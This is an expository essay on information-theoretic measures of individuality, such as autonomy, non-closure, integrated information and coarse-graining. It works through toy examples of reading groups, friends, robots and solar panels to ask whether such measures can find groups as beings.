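Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi (2026) object in *Community First Theory*, a study of single-celled *Tetrahymena*, that a completely isolated system also satisfies nC = 0. They look instead for cells whose A* − A is near zero but that still share information with their neighbours. They also check A*, and the copying group shows why this is necessary. The group has no autonomy, even though its next location shares 1 bit with the film club and its A* − A is zero.

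### Who gets the credit

The matching group is the reason for having two measures of autonomy. The reading group's next location can be predicted equally well from its own present location and from the film club's. A* counts all of this predictability as the reading group's autonomy, and A counts none of it. The records aren't enough to tell which measure is right, because the film club may be following the reading group, the reading group may be following the film club, or each may be staying put for its own reasons.

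Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues, who proposed both measures in a Santa Fe Institute working paper, recommend A, which conditions on the environment, when the system cannot influence the environment, and A*, which ignores the environment, when the system fully controls it. (Their version of A conditions on the environment's whole history, which the table simplifies to its present state.) The published abstract, *Autonomy* (2008), still calls the measure a "tentative proposal". The rule is sensible, but applying it requires already knowing which way the influence runs. This is easier to know for artificial agents, because a researcher who builds the environment can read off what affects what. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* applies the two measures to such agents. A family and its neighbours usually influence each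 other, without either side being in control.

Using A* where the rule calls for A makes a system that follows its environment look autonomous. The 2020 paper gives an example with a one-bit system and a one-bit environment, which is random at every step in the first case and tends to keep its state in the second. In the second case, when the system depends strongly on the environment, A* is high while A and nC are low. Krakauer and colleagues interpret this as the system adapting and taking in the information that used to flow from outside.

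In the paper's example, the lasting environment keeps its state about 98% of the time. If the film club does the same, and the reading group still copies it with a week's delay, the reading group's A* rises from 0 to 0.87 bits and its nC falls from 1 to 0.13. Both measures change even though the reading group copies exactly as before, because the film club changes state less often. Only A stays at zero, as it should for a pure follower.

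The hundred radio listeners also score higher as a group, for the same reason. If the station repeats yesterday's result on nine mornings out of ten, A* is 0.20 bits for one listener and about 0.53 bits for all hundred together. The group's A* is higher, and its nC is practically zero, because the listeners' combined whereabouts reveal almost for certain what the station broadcast. A hundred strangers therefore look like a closed individual that predicts its own future better than any of its members does. A is zero here too, provided somebody has recorded the broadcast.

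A result in the 2014 preprint can reveal outside influence even when nobody has recorded the environment. If a system is closed, its present state contains everything in its past that helps predict its future. More generally, its earlier states can't add more than nC to the prediction, as long as the system and the environment together form a Markov chain. Suppose the film club never moves. A switching group then alternates between pub and library in some towns and stays put in others, and its last two meetings reveal which. The group's history adds a full bit, so something outside must be influencing it, even if the researcher has never heard of the film club. But a history that adds nothing doesn't rule out outside influence. When the copying group follows a film club that chooses at random each week, the group's history adds nothing, although the film club determines its every move.

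### Organisms, colonies and tornadoes

The 2020 paper assigns a form of individuality to each measure:

- *Organismal individuality* is A*. Krakauer's examples in Quanta Magazine are humans, other mammals and birds, which organise themselves to a large extent.
- *Colonial individuality* is A. An ant colony or a spider's web depends partly on its surroundings for support but keeps some structure of its own.
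- *Environmentally determined*, or driven, individuality is nC. A tornado is the standard case, since it falls apart when the temperature and moisture around it change.

To explain these choices, Krakauer and colleagues split the information about S′ into four parts: what only the system provides, what only the environment provides, what each provides by itself, and what the two provide only jointly (synergy). Each reading group is a pure case of one part. The settled group's bit comes only from the group and the copying group's only from the film club. Either club supplies the matching group's bit, and the switching group's bit is all synergy. In these terms,

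A* = system only + either
A = system only + synergy
nC = environment only + synergy
A* − A = either − synergy

The researchers admit that there are competing ways to calculate the four parts, but the choice doesn't affect A*, A or nC, which follow from the chain rule.

The three forms of individuality overlap, so they are better treated as scores than as types. The settled group has the highest possible score for both organismal and colonial individuality, and the switching group has the highest for both colonial and driven. The copying group scores 1 as a driven individual but doesn't meet the original definition of an individual, because it carries no information from its past into its future.

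The 2014 preprint interprets nC more strictly. A high value suggests that the researcher has chosen the wrong unit and is looking at a collection of poorly integrated parts. By 2020, the same value could indicate a driven individual such as a vortex. This change admits more kinds of individuals but makes the theory harder to refute, because a candidate that fails as an organism can always be counted as a driven individual instead.

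The two versions also disagree about communities, which matters more for the group proposal. According to the preprint, each organism should have a high A, and a community or colony should have a high A* − A. Krakauer and colleagues expect this difference to be high when an individual and its environment have "complex synergistic relationships". But under the formula, synergy lowers A* − A, and the switching group, which is purely synergistic, has the lowest value in the table. Krakauer and colleagues note a few pages earlier in the preprint that A* is smaller than A for an exclusive or.

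The 2020 paper corrects this by making A the colonial measure. It still uses A* − A, but to compare what a system has already encoded about its environment with what it has to work out through continuing interaction. The correction changes which groups look like communities, as the matching group ranks first by the 2014 measure but ties for last by the 2020 one.

Maxwell Ramstead, whose algorithm with Beck tracked the burning fuse, told Quanta Magazine that the theory needs something more to separate living things from hurricanes. He thinks it leaves out how an organism maintains its own boundary. The 2020 paper partly addresses this by saying that an individual also needs some robustness or ability to correct errors, and that this self-preservation helps distinguish biological from merely physical phenomena. But none of the measures tests for self-preservation, so a settled reading group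 whose members work hard to keep it going has the same A* as a stone that stays in place.

### The search for a boundary

So far, we have been told which variables belong to the reading group. To find an individual in raw data, both versions of the theory propose starting with a few variables and adding more. If adding a variable improves the system's prediction of its own future, the variable probably belongs to the individual. If it doesn't, the search has needlessly included part of the environment. The preprint describes the individual as the largest set whose self-prediction doesn't improve when more variables are added.

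Unfortunately, A* never falls when the set grows. Let D be the variable we add and D′ its next state. The enlarged system's autonomy is the mutual information between S and D now and S and D at the next step. Applying the chain rule twice gives

new A* = I(S′,D′ ; S,D)
= I(S′ ; S,D) + I(D′ ; S,D | S′)
= I(S′ ; S) + I(S′ ; D | S) + I(D′ ; S,D | S′)

The first term is the old A*. The other two are conditional mutual informations, which can't be negative because learning something never increases average uncertainty.

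The proof for A is similar. Let R be what remains of the environment after D has moved inside, so that the old A was I(S′ ; S | D,R). Then

new A = I(S′,D′ ; S,D | R)
= I(S′,D′ ; D | R) + I(S′,D′ ; S | D,R)
= I(S′,D′ ; D | R) + I(S′ ; S | D,R) + I(D′ ; S | D,R,S′)

The middle term is the old A and the others can't be negative, so A never falls either.

In most data, the highest-scoring set therefore contains every variable. According to the preprint, adding the limbs of a second animal should not help to predict the first. That is correct about the first animal, since I(S′ ; D | S) is then zero. But A* measures how well the enlarged system predicts all of itself, including the second animal, whose behaviour is also predictable. For example, a settled reading group in York and a settled chess club in Lima each have an A* of 1 bit, and together they have an A* of 2 bits. A* stays the same only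 when the added variable, such as a fresh coin toss, neither helps to predict the system nor has anything new and predictable about it.

Both papers state that the measures can't decrease when something is added to the system, but only the 2020 paper concludes that they are therefore "not sufficient to detect the precise boundaries between individuals". It suggests adding a penalty for size but doesn't specify what the penalty should be. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* interprets the theory as requiring that any addition make a system's self-prediction worse, which can't happen with A* or A as currently defined.

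We could instead keep the target fixed and measure only how well the enlarged set predicts the original S′. The chess club would then add nothing, but everything that affects the reading group would add something, including the film club and the weather. The search would therefore include the causes of the group's behaviour along with its members. A search that adds one variable at a time can also stop too early. If the group's next move depends on whether exactly one of two other clubs is in the pub, neither club seems to improve the prediction until both are included.

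Non-closure is more promising because it can go either way:

new nC = nC − I(S′ ; D | S) + I(D′ ; R | S,D,S′)

The subtracted term is influence that used to cross the boundary and now stays inside. The added term is the remaining environment's influence on the new member. The 2020 paper suggests looking for additions that both raise autonomy and lower nC. Two small cases show that this works better than using either measure alone.

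In the first example, Lea and Max are friends, and every Saturday each goes where the other went the Saturday before. The sample again contains thousands of such pairs, whose starting places are independent. A stranger who ignores Lea and Max alternates between the same two places. In the second example, a detective goes every day where a suspect was the day before. The suspect stays in the same place on 98% of days.

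| System | A* (bits) | nC (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Lea | 0 | 1 |
| Lea and Max | 2 | 0 |
| Lea, Max and the stranger | 3 | 0 |
| Detective | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Detective and suspect | 1 | 0 |

Adding Max to Lea raises A* and lowers nC, so the search includes him. Adding the stranger raises A* but can't lower nC, which is already zero, so the search stops at the two friends. It finds the correct group without being given the group's size.

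But the search also joins the detective to the suspect, who doesn't know that the detective exists. This happens because adding a variable lowers nC whenever that variable influences the system more than the rest of the world influences the variable. A strong cause that is itself hard to influence always meets this condition, and adding it also raises A* if it is at all predictable. The search would therefore count the weather as part of a farmer. We also can't just choose the set with the lowest nC overall, because the whole data set has no environment, so its nC is zero.

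### What the records have to contain

The reading group example needs thousands of towns because a settled group that has met in the same pub for ten years has an A* of zero when measured from its own records alone, just as the couple who never leave their house share zero bits. A* is 1 bit only across many towns, where some settled groups meet in the pub and others in the library. Anyone asking whether a particular group is an individual must therefore decide which other groups to compare it with. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* makes the related point that information measures for artificial agents depend on the sampled behaviour and the task environment, so they aren't intrinsic properties of the agent.

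The time step matters as much. The reading group that copies a rarely moving film club has an A* of 0.87 bits from one week to the next, but only 0.02 bits from one year to the next. Krakauer and colleagues call the choice of time scale critical, since regularities disappear at very short and very long intervals. They hope the search will reveal the right variables and time scales, but they told Quanta Magazine that they were nowhere near having a useful algorithm.

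*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026), a preprint largely written by an AI system, criticises the theory for needing a whole ensemble of cases. The preprint also notes that the theory compares fixed sets of variables from one step to the next, so it cannot represent turnover, splitting or merging. The company with ten remote employees is therefore as hard to follow as it was with a Markov blanket. Doubrovinski's alternative tracks a disturbance through a single simulated history. This requires repeated interventions on a known system, so it is of little use for families.

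### Individuals as useful summaries

In *A coarse-graining account of individuality* (2023), the philosopher of biology Bourrat thinks the theory concentrates too much on accuracy. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide the world into a system and an environment, or 1,022 for ten variables. Krakauer and colleagues in effect rank these by how well the system predicts itself. Bourrat would also count how much computation the prediction takes. The idea comes partly from a model of lichens by Libby and colleagues, in which describing whole lichens instead of separate algae and fungi loses some accuracy but saves computation.

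*Coarse-graining* means replacing a detailed description with a simpler one, as when somebody rounds measurements to the nearest centimetre. Bourrat's test compares two predictions. For the *truthful* prediction, we follow every small part forward in time and then summarise the result. For the *projected* prediction, we summarise the parts first and then follow only the summary. If C_T and C_P are the two results, the error is

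δ = C_T − C_P

and the summary is acceptable if δ is below some threshold θ. When the error is small, we lose little by treating the collections as individuals and forgetting about their parts.

Bourrat's illustration has twelve swimming cells in groups of three. In one group, the cells head at 240°, 220° and 200°. The average is 220°, and no cell differs from it by more than 20°, so a single larger creature heading at 220° is a fair summary of the group. In another population, the cells in the corresponding group head at 350°, 240° and 80°. Bourrat gives their average as about 223°, with a largest error of 143°. Averaging them properly as directions on a circle gives about 355° and a largest error of 115°, which is hardly better. These three cells would soon scatter, so a prediction that put them all in one place would be badly wrong.

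Cells can also head the same way merely because food lies in that direction, which is the same problem as with the radio audience. Bourrat has two answers. One is to check whether the error stays low in every state of the environment, which again requires a record of the environment. The other is to test several traits. Cells that swim together towards food may scatter when a light comes on, whereas the parts of a real organism should stay together in both situations. Testing several traits is a useful addition to the measures so far because a researcher can do it without knowing the common cause. The radio listeners all go to the park on the same days, but there's no reason they should eat at the same time or catch colds from one another, as members of a household probably would. The test could still miss couples who divide up their work and so behave differently in most respects, unless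 somebody finds a better way to summarise the results than averaging them.

A* never falls when we enlarge the system, so it favours the largest one. Prediction error alone, δ, favours not grouping anything, because a truthful prediction from the smallest parts has no summarising error. Bourrat recognises this and explains that people use summaries because measurement and computing power are limited. If a scientist can perform 100 operations, and each entity takes one operation per time step, the scientist can follow ten entities for ten steps, or two collectives that replace them for fifty. Measuring the parts may also be impossible without damaging the whole.

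Bourrat therefore regards higher-level individuals as summaries that are often indispensable. He calls their status "quasi-ontological", meaning that scientists are justified in treating a multicellular organism as a real thing when they can't make the cell-by-cell prediction. He doesn't claim that evolution has created a new level of reality beyond the cells.

This theory is more modest than Krakauer's and clearer about where human choices come in. Somebody has to set θ, which Bourrat says depends on the context and on measurement error, as well as the limit on computation and the time horizon. He expects different groupings to do best over very different periods, so the same people might be best described as a party over one evening and as several families over a decade. But if a summary counts as an individual because the detailed prediction takes too much computation, a faster computer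 could remove that status without any change in the group. And when twelve cells all swim in exactly the same direction, every way of dividing them into threes has the same zero error, so this trait can't be used to tell which three belong together.

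## Choosing between a cell, a person and a company

Krakauer's measure of self-prediction, A*, never falls when a researcher adds a variable, so it favours the largest system in the data, while Bourrat's prediction error favours the smallest parts. A rule for finding beings has to pick out systems between these extremes. The commenter who proposed group membranes wanted one rule that would draw the boundary at the cell membrane for a bacterium and at the skin for a person, and would also find friendships and companies.

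### Naming the humans

The simplest way to choose the scale is to hardcode it by writing a list of protected beings into the rule. The commenter accepted such a list only as a backstop, because it could leave out dogs, or people outside a particular state.

A list may leave out dogs only by oversight, and its writers can add them once somebody points this out. But writers who work for one state have a reason to leave out foreigners, who may have no way to object. A measure that uses only physical data would at least treat citizens and foreigners alike, because citizenship doesn't affect a body's chemistry.

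Somebody also has to apply the list to the data. That is easy enough for "humans", because people rarely disagree about where one human body ends, but they do disagree about whether a family includes the lodger or the ex-husband. One could therefore name the individuals, including dogs, and use a measure only for groups. This would give up on finding bacteria and people with the same formula, but keep the part of the proposal that deals with friendships.

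### Four scores

Nora, Otto, Lea and Max each spend every Saturday either in the park or at home. Nora and Otto are strangers, and each makes the same choice as on the previous Saturday 90% of the time. Lea and Max, the friends from the previous section, each go where the other went the Saturday before. The sample again contains thousands of such pairs, and independent coin tosses decide where each person starts.

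Knowing where Nora is now leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about where she will be next, so her A* is 0.531 bits. Otto's is the same, and because the two are independent, their joint A* is 1.062 bits. Lea and Max, as before, each have an A* of 0, but their joint A* is 2 bits.

There are at least four ways to turn these figures into a score for a group:

- *Raw self-prediction* is A* itself.
- The *per-member score* is A* divided by the number of members.
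- *Whole minus sum* is the group's A* minus the members' separate A*s.
- For the *weakest cut*, we split the group into two parts and subtract the parts' A*s from the group's. We do this for every possible split and keep the lowest result.

The last row of the table adds Ivo, who never moves during a sample. He stays at home in half of the samples and in the park in the other half, so his A* is 1 bit.

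| Group | Raw | Per member | Whole minus sum | Weakest cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.531 | 0.531 | – | – |
| Nora and Otto | 1.062 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Lea | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Lea and Max | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Lea, Max and Ivo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Raw self-prediction ranks the two strangers together above either of them alone, although they have nothing to do with each other. The per-member score is the same for Nora alone as for Nora with Otto. Whole minus sum gets both pairs right, giving 0 bits for the strangers and 2 bits for the friends.

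None of the first three scores excludes Ivo. The raw score rises to 3 bits when he joins, and the other two stay the same. The per-member score would exclude an outsider who was less predictable than the group's average. For example, adding Nora to the two friends lowers it from 1 to 0.84. But adding Ivo to Nora and Otto raises it from 0.53 to 0.69, and adding a steady outsider to any group of erratic people tends to raise it in the same way.

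Ivo is excluded only if we score the group by its weakest cut. Separating him from the two friends gives 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, because his future depends only on himself and their futures depend only on each other. Biehl's final score for a pattern also used the weakest cut.

The weakest cut has its own flaw, though, because it can score an inseparable couple below two strangers. Suppose Rosa and Sam always spend Saturday together and repeat last week's choice 90% of the time. Each has an A* of 0.531 bits, and so does the pair, because whoever knows where Rosa is also knows where Sam is. The pair's score is therefore 0.531 − 1.062 = −0.531 bits.

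Whole minus sum also correctly excludes the radio audience as a single being. When the station usually repeats yesterday's result, two listeners score −0.08 bits and a hundred score about −19 bits, whereas integration gave the audience a very high score. But in passive records, a couple who move together look much like two strangers who obey the same broadcast, so a formula that excludes the strangers will also exclude the couple.

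### Cutting causes

Integrated information theory (IIT), the theory of consciousness that Tononi developed after the cluster index, applies the weakest cut to causes instead of records. Integrated information differs from integration as defined in the earlier sections, which compares entropies at one moment. Whether or not IIT is right about consciousness, it includes a detailed procedure for deciding which set of parts counts as one thing.

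Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out the procedure roughly as follows:

1. List the probabilities of every next state after an experimenter has put the units into each possible present state.
2. Pick a candidate system and hold everything outside it fixed in its current state.
3. Find the next state, and likewise the previous state, about which the system's current state gives the most *intrinsic information*.
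4. Cut the system in every permitted way and find the cut that loses the least of this information. The loss, taken from the weaker of the cause and effect sides, is the *integrated information*, written φ.
5. Compare φ between all the candidates that overlap.

For the next state s′ and the present state s, the intrinsic information is

p(s′ | s) · log₂ [ p(s′ | s) / p(s′) ]

where p(s′) is the probability of s′ when all present states are equally likely. The logarithm measures how far the system beats chance, and the factor in front measures how reliably it leads to that one state.

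This formula includes the penalty for size that Krakauer and colleagues wanted but did not specify. A person who stays in the same place as last week 90% of the time has 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.76 bits. For several such people, the logarithm grows with each person added, but the chance that they all stay put shrinks. The product peaks at 2.96 bits for nine or ten people and falls to 2.06 for twenty. If each person stayed put 99% of the time, the peak would come at 99 or 100 people. Nobody has to set a maximum size in advance, although the peak depends heavily on how noisy the members are.

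Using interventions also solves some problems that the earlier measures could not. With the broadcast held fixed, radio listeners have no effect on one another, so a cut between them loses nothing and φ is zero. φ might be higher for Rosa and Sam. If an experimenter put Rosa in the park and Sam at home, and each then went looking for the other, a cut between them would lose something.

A cut can also remove influence in only one direction. The detective has no influence on the suspect, so cutting in that direction loses nothing, and the two don't count as one system even though the suspect strongly affects the detective. Albantakis and colleagues call such weak or one-way divisions "fault lines". Weinbaum and Veitas thought that lasting coordination needs influence in both directions, which this rule requires. But under this rule Cara and Dan, the friends from the first section, wouldn't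 count as one system either, because Dan only ever follows Cara.

Step 1 is hard to carry out because the theory requires the results of putting the system into every possible starting state. If each person can be in one of two places, a family of four has 16 possible starting states, and a school class of thirty has more than a billion. Albantakis and colleagues apply their method to very simple simulated networks, and they call the theory a work in progress. In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, Tegmark (2016) described the existing ways of measuring integration as computationally unfeasible in practice.

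### One being at a time

Step 5 of IIT determines the scale. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate it with three linked units. A single unit has a φ of 0.06, that unit and a second one together have 0.17, and all three have 0.13. The pair has the highest value, so under the *exclusion postulate* it counts as a system and every candidate that overlaps with it does not. The postulate is based on the principle that "what exists is what exists the most", and in the theory's terms the overlapping candidates are excluded from existence.

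That contradicts the group proposal. A friendship contains the friends, so they always overlap, and exclusion never lets the friendship and the friends both count. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, discuss almost this exact case. Two people talking form a system that one can't cut without losing something, but its integrated information is far below that of the relevant part of each brain, so only the two people count. Tononi and Koch draw the same conclusion about the 300 million citizens of the United States. In their small example network, five tightly linked clusters score 0.19 each and the whole network scores 0.03, so there are five beings and not six.

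Even without the friendship, the order of comparison can matter. Suppose there are four neighbours in a row. The first and second score 3 together, the second and third score 2, the third and fourth score 1, and all other combinations score less. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) restates the rule as a local maximum, so a system must score higher than every other system that shares a member with it. The last pair fails because the middle pair scores higher, even though the middle pair also fails because the first pair scores higher still. Albantakis and colleagues instead find the best system first and then look for the next one. The first pair rules out the middle pair, so the last pair counts.

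Exclusion can also make beings vanish abruptly. Suppose two people's joint score rises slowly until it passes both of their individual scores. The two people would then stop counting as beings and the couple would start, although hardly anything about them had changed. Kramer raises a similar objection in *What it might be like to be a group agent*. According to IIT, a camera is slightly conscious, and Kramer asks why it should lose this consciousness when it becomes the eye of a conscious robot.

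Tononi and Koch argue for exclusion on the grounds that a person has one definite experience at any moment, without a smaller or larger one superimposed on it. That may be true, but it doesn't easily extend to beings in general. Mira belongs to her company and her family at the same time, and nothing about her own experience seems to rule this out. Someone who wants to find groups could therefore keep the weakest cut and drop exclusion. The rule would then allow nested beings but would no longer provide a way to choose between them.

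In the lecture *First-principles definitions of agents*, Baltieri (2023) lists opposite weaknesses for Krakauer's theory and IIT. Krakauer's theory allows individuals at many levels but has no clear rule for dividing agents from their environment. IIT has a formal way to search across scales but defines agency at only one of them.

### Work groups, Wikipedia and the internet

A simplified version of φ has already produced results for real groups. The original needs a complete model of how a system changes state, so Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, devised two versions for ordinary records. The first is the weakest cut from the table, with a delay of τ:

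φ = I(Xₜ₋τ ; Xₜ) − [ I(M¹ₜ₋τ ; M¹ₜ) + I(M²ₜ₋τ ; M²ₜ) ]

Here X is the whole group, and M¹ and M² are the two parts that are most independent of each other.

Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, used this version on 68 groups of four people who worked together on tasks such as thinking up uses for a brick. Some groups sat together and talked, and the researchers recorded who was speaking in every fifth of a second. Other groups could only type messages, and the researchers recorded who wrote each line. They also gave each group a *collective intelligence* score based on its results across the tasks.

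Groups with a higher φ tended to have higher collective intelligence, with a correlation of 0.37, or about 14% of the variation between groups. Without one borderline outlier, the correlation was 0.29, still statistically significant. The pattern of who spoke when was evidently connected with how well people worked together, even though φ was calculated without using anything they said.

In a second study, of 999 Wikipedia articles, Engel and Malone found higher φ among the editors of better articles, after allowing for the number of editors and how much each one did. In a third, they found that φ rose over six years in samples of 100 computers that sent data over an internet backbone. The samples stayed the same size, so growth in the number of computers doesn't explain the rise. The trend disappeared when they picked the computers purely at random instead of following the connections between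 them.

These last two studies used a version of whole minus sum because the number of possible cuts grows too fast with group size. The researchers could check every two-way cut only in groups of up to 14 editors, and a group of 14 has 8,191 of them. For groups up to that size, whole minus sum had a correlation of 0.83 with the score from checking every cut. That is good enough for ranking articles but less reassuring for finding the edge of a group, since Ivo completely changes one score and doesn't affect the other.

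Members who hardly ever vary also drop out of the calculation of φ. When it failed or gave impossible values, as it did for about a fifth of the Wikipedia cases and two-thirds of the internet cases, Engel and Malone removed the 5% of members with the least variation and tried again, as often as necessary. They reasoned that members with almost no entropy have almost no effect on φ. In a record of one real trio, Ivo would be among the first removed, because his 1 bit exists only across many samples. So would a moderator who steps in once a year to stop a quarrel that would have broken up the group.

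The most useful result for the scale problem may be how they chose the time scale. For the groups that talked, they tried a range of delays and took the one with the highest average φ, about 2 seconds. For the internet, they varied the length of the time step and found that φ peaked at 100 milliseconds. Both are close to how long a reply takes, in speech or over a network, though nobody had to enter the length of a conversational pause. This method comes closer to a rule for choosing τ than anything in the earlier sections.

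However, the experimenters had put the groups of four together, and Wikipedia listed each article's editors. The measure was good at comparing these known groups, but it wasn't tested on finding groups. A harder test would pool the recordings of all 272 participants as if everyone had talked at once, and see whether the measure could identify the original groups among about 223 million possible groups of four.

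### Whether companies are too easy to cut

The philosopher Christian List doubts that real organisations would have a high φ. In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2015), he accepts that firms and courts can be agents with beliefs and aims, but uses IIT to argue that they have little or no experience of their own. Eric Schwitzgebel had argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. List's main argument is about the size of φ and doesn't depend on exclusion, so it is relevant to group membranes even for someone who doesn't care about consciousness.

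List uses a simple definition of φ from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The calculation cuts a system in two, replaces one side with random inputs and measures the resulting uncertainty about what the other side does next. It then repeats this with the sides swapped and adds the two results. φ is the sum for the weakest cut, which is the cut where the sum divided by the size of the smaller side is lowest. For Lea and Max, φ is 2 bits.

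List gives three reasons to expect a low value for organisations. Many consist of departments that deal mostly with their own affairs. A board of directors would still function fairly well if a random process replaced one part. And most information processing happens inside the members' heads, with much less between them.

We can check the second reason on a small board. Suppose nine directors vote yes or no, and each then adopts the majority's view. If the votes are random, one director changes the result only when the other eight split evenly, which happens 27% of the time. Replacing that director with a coin toss therefore creates only 0.27 bits of uncertainty about the others, as List would expect. But replacing the other eight creates 0.95 bits of uncertainty about the ninth. The weakest cut is between four directors and five, where the corresponding figures add up to a φ of 1.41 bits.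 So the nine directors score lower than Lea and Max, mainly because they share only one yes-or-no result.

The third reason has some mathematics behind it. Let A and B be the two sides of a cut, with primes for the next step, and suppose that chance affects each side separately. Then

I(A′,B′ ; A,B) ≤ I(A′ ; A,B) + I(B′ ; A,B)
= [I(A′ ; A) + I(A′ ; B | A)] + [I(B′ ; B) + I(B′ ; A | B)]

Subtracting the self-prediction of each side leaves

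score of the cut ≤ I(A′ ; B | A) + I(B′ ; A | B)

The right-hand side is the transfer entropy from B to A plus the transfer entropy from A to B. A group's score in the records therefore cannot exceed the amount of information that passes between its two most separate parts. Two friends exchange only what they say and show to each other, which is presumably far less than what passes between the halves of either friend's brain. This would explain why a scale rule based on cuts tends to select people rather than friendships.

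Kramer answers each of List's reasons with examples of closer cooperation. A company's publicity department may not need to know what its personnel department is doing, but soldiers in a platoon constantly tell each other where the enemy is. If a random process replaced one player in a tennis doubles pair, the other would have to cover the whole court. Long-term couples divide up what they remember, with one knowing the birthdays and the other knowing where the passports are. They also remember some things only when they talk to each other.

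These examples show that groups differ, and List's argument was about typical large organisations. Kramer also argues more generally that only information relevant to the group's task matters. The tennis pair may well score highly if the data contain only the positions of the ball and the players, but it will score far below either player if the data include everything in both players' heads. Both calculations would be correct, so somebody has to decide what the data should contain before finding out whether the pair or the player is the being.

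### Adding up the membranes

The commenter proposed handling overlap with the weighted sum over all membranes, so that Mira, her family and her company all count. But in a set of n friends who are all close to one another, each person belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 groups of two or more, which is 511 for ten friends. An eleventh friend roughly doubles that number, so without some correction, the overlapping subgroups of large, sociable families would make up almost all of the sum.

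The commenter wanted individual humans to have most of the weight. If all the groups among ten friends have equal weight, that requires each individual to count more than 101 times as much as each group. In a close-knit class of thirty, each individual would have to count about 36 million times as much. Group weights therefore have to shrink very quickly as groups get bigger, or be zero for nearly all groups. Exclusion is the most drastic version of the second option, because it gives one candidate all the weight and every overlapping candidate none.

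Using the weakest cut as the weight would remove groups with unrelated members, such as Lea, Max and Ivo, but the calculation would be enormous. A class of thirty has about 103 trillion combinations of a group and a two-way cut. The result would also be odd in small cases. Lea and Max score 2 bits together, but each is a single variable in the data and can't predict itself, so the friendship would get all the weight and the friends none. Comparing people with friendships would therefore require data on what goes on inside each person. Comparing cells with people would likewise require data from inside each cell.

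It also isn't clear which version of integrated information to use. *Be careful what you measure* compares six versions on simple networks and reports that no two agreed consistently across all the analyses, even though all six were attempts to measure roughly the same thing.

List offers a moral basis for setting the weights. He holds that only individual people, and perhaps individual animals, matter in their own right, and that organisations matter through what they do for individuals. Every group would then have a basic weight of zero. This is close to hardcoding the weights, but List gives an argument for it, which hardcoding would not require. His view would also avoid counting the same harm twice. Cutting off the two sisters' letters hurts each sister, and a separate entry for the sisterhood might only count those harms again.

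The ranking also depends on how the researcher describes the data. The researcher could record where Nora is and whether she and Otto are in the same place, instead of recording where each of them is. Both descriptions contain the same facts, but whole minus sum rises from 0 to 0.21 bits for the strangers under the new one, because a move by Nora now changes both entries. For Lea and Max, the same change lowers the score from 2 bits to 1.

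The time step matters even more. If the researcher records only every second Saturday, Lea and Max swap places twice between records and are always back where they started. The data look the same as for two people who stay put independently of each other, so their score is zero. Combined with the new description, this reverses the ranking, and the strangers score 0.20 bits while the friends score zero.

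Choosing the interval with the highest φ, as Engel and Malone did, would again select a weekly record for Lea and Max. But groups that interact on different timescales are still hard to compare. Suppose two people chatting at a bus stop score 0.1 bits with a delay of 2 seconds. Lea and Max score 2 bits, twenty times as many, but take a week to produce them. In bits per second, the chat scores about 15,000 times higher than the friendship.

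Albantakis and colleagues would apply the maximum to these choices as well, keeping whichever units, states and time steps give the highest φ. This rule is general and isn't defined in terms of humans, but it requires repeating the search through every group and every cut for each possible way of describing the data.

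## What happened when the measures were run on data

Four recent studies applied measures like these to real or simulated data. One looked for agents in unlabelled data, one compared groups of different sizes in simulated ecosystems, one followed single cells as they multiplied, and one tested when ten language models become more than a collection. None of the researchers could search every group, description and time step, so they chose some of these beforehand.

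### Robots and solar panels

Gunnar Zarncke, a software engineer who runs a German nonprofit for AI alignment research, posted a program called Unsupervised Agent Discovery on LessWrong in December 2025. Its input is a table of numbers that change over time, with no labels showing which numbers belong to which agent. The program has five steps:

1. Drop the variables that hardly ever change.
2. Sort the rest into N clusters, so that variables with high mutual information end up together.
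3. Check whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, up to a tolerance ε.
4. If the check fails, reduce N and go back to step 2.
5. Divide each cluster's variables into sensory, active and internal ones, and treat everything else as its environment.

In Critch's letters, with V for the interior, A and P for the active and passive boundary and E for the environment, the check in step 3 is

I(V′ ; E′ | V, A, P) ≤ ε

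This is the information that the next interior and the next environment share, given the current state of the whole cluster. Critch's infiltration uses the present environment, E, instead of the next one, so the two measures can disagree. The prankster who tossed a coin before each attack on Jo and Kim's calendar would pass this check, because his next toss is independent of his last one.

Zarncke ran the program on simulated agents, simple machines with a few possible states, and recorded all their variables. He describes the failures in words and gives no success rates. The program merged agents that interacted or shared resources into a single agent. For example, suppose two robots share a charger, and a coin toss decides which of them uses it in the next minute. Even someone who knows everything about the first robot can't predict its next battery level, which rises exactly when the other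 robot's doesn't. The two next levels therefore share 1 bit of information. If the tolerance is below 1 bit, the check fails and the program reduces N until both robots are in one cluster, where the link between them no longer crosses a boundary.

Step 4 only reduces N, so the program moves towards fewer and larger clusters. In the extreme case, it puts every active variable into one cluster, which passes because nothing is left outside. A higher tolerance would keep the two robots in separate clusters. But the program stops at the first N that passes, so with a high tolerance it could stop while one robot is still split across several clusters, which means that ε partly sets the scale of the clusters it finds.

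Zarncke thinks the mergers make sense, because a strict blanket requires agents to be independent and interacting agents are not. Someone who believes in shared beings might welcome the mergers, but each variable belongs to only one cluster, so the cluster replaces the two robots instead of adding a third being.

The other kind of merger is harder to defend. Solar panels that stood apart but all responded to the sun in the same way also came out as one agent. Suppose there are two panels, each with a sensor that shows whether the light is bright or dull and a memory that holds the sensor's reading from a minute earlier. The light stays the same from one minute to the next 90% of the time. The two sensors share 1 bit of information, and so do the two memories, but a sensor shares only 0.53 bits with the memory in its own panel. Step 2 therefore groups the two sensors together and the two memories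 together.

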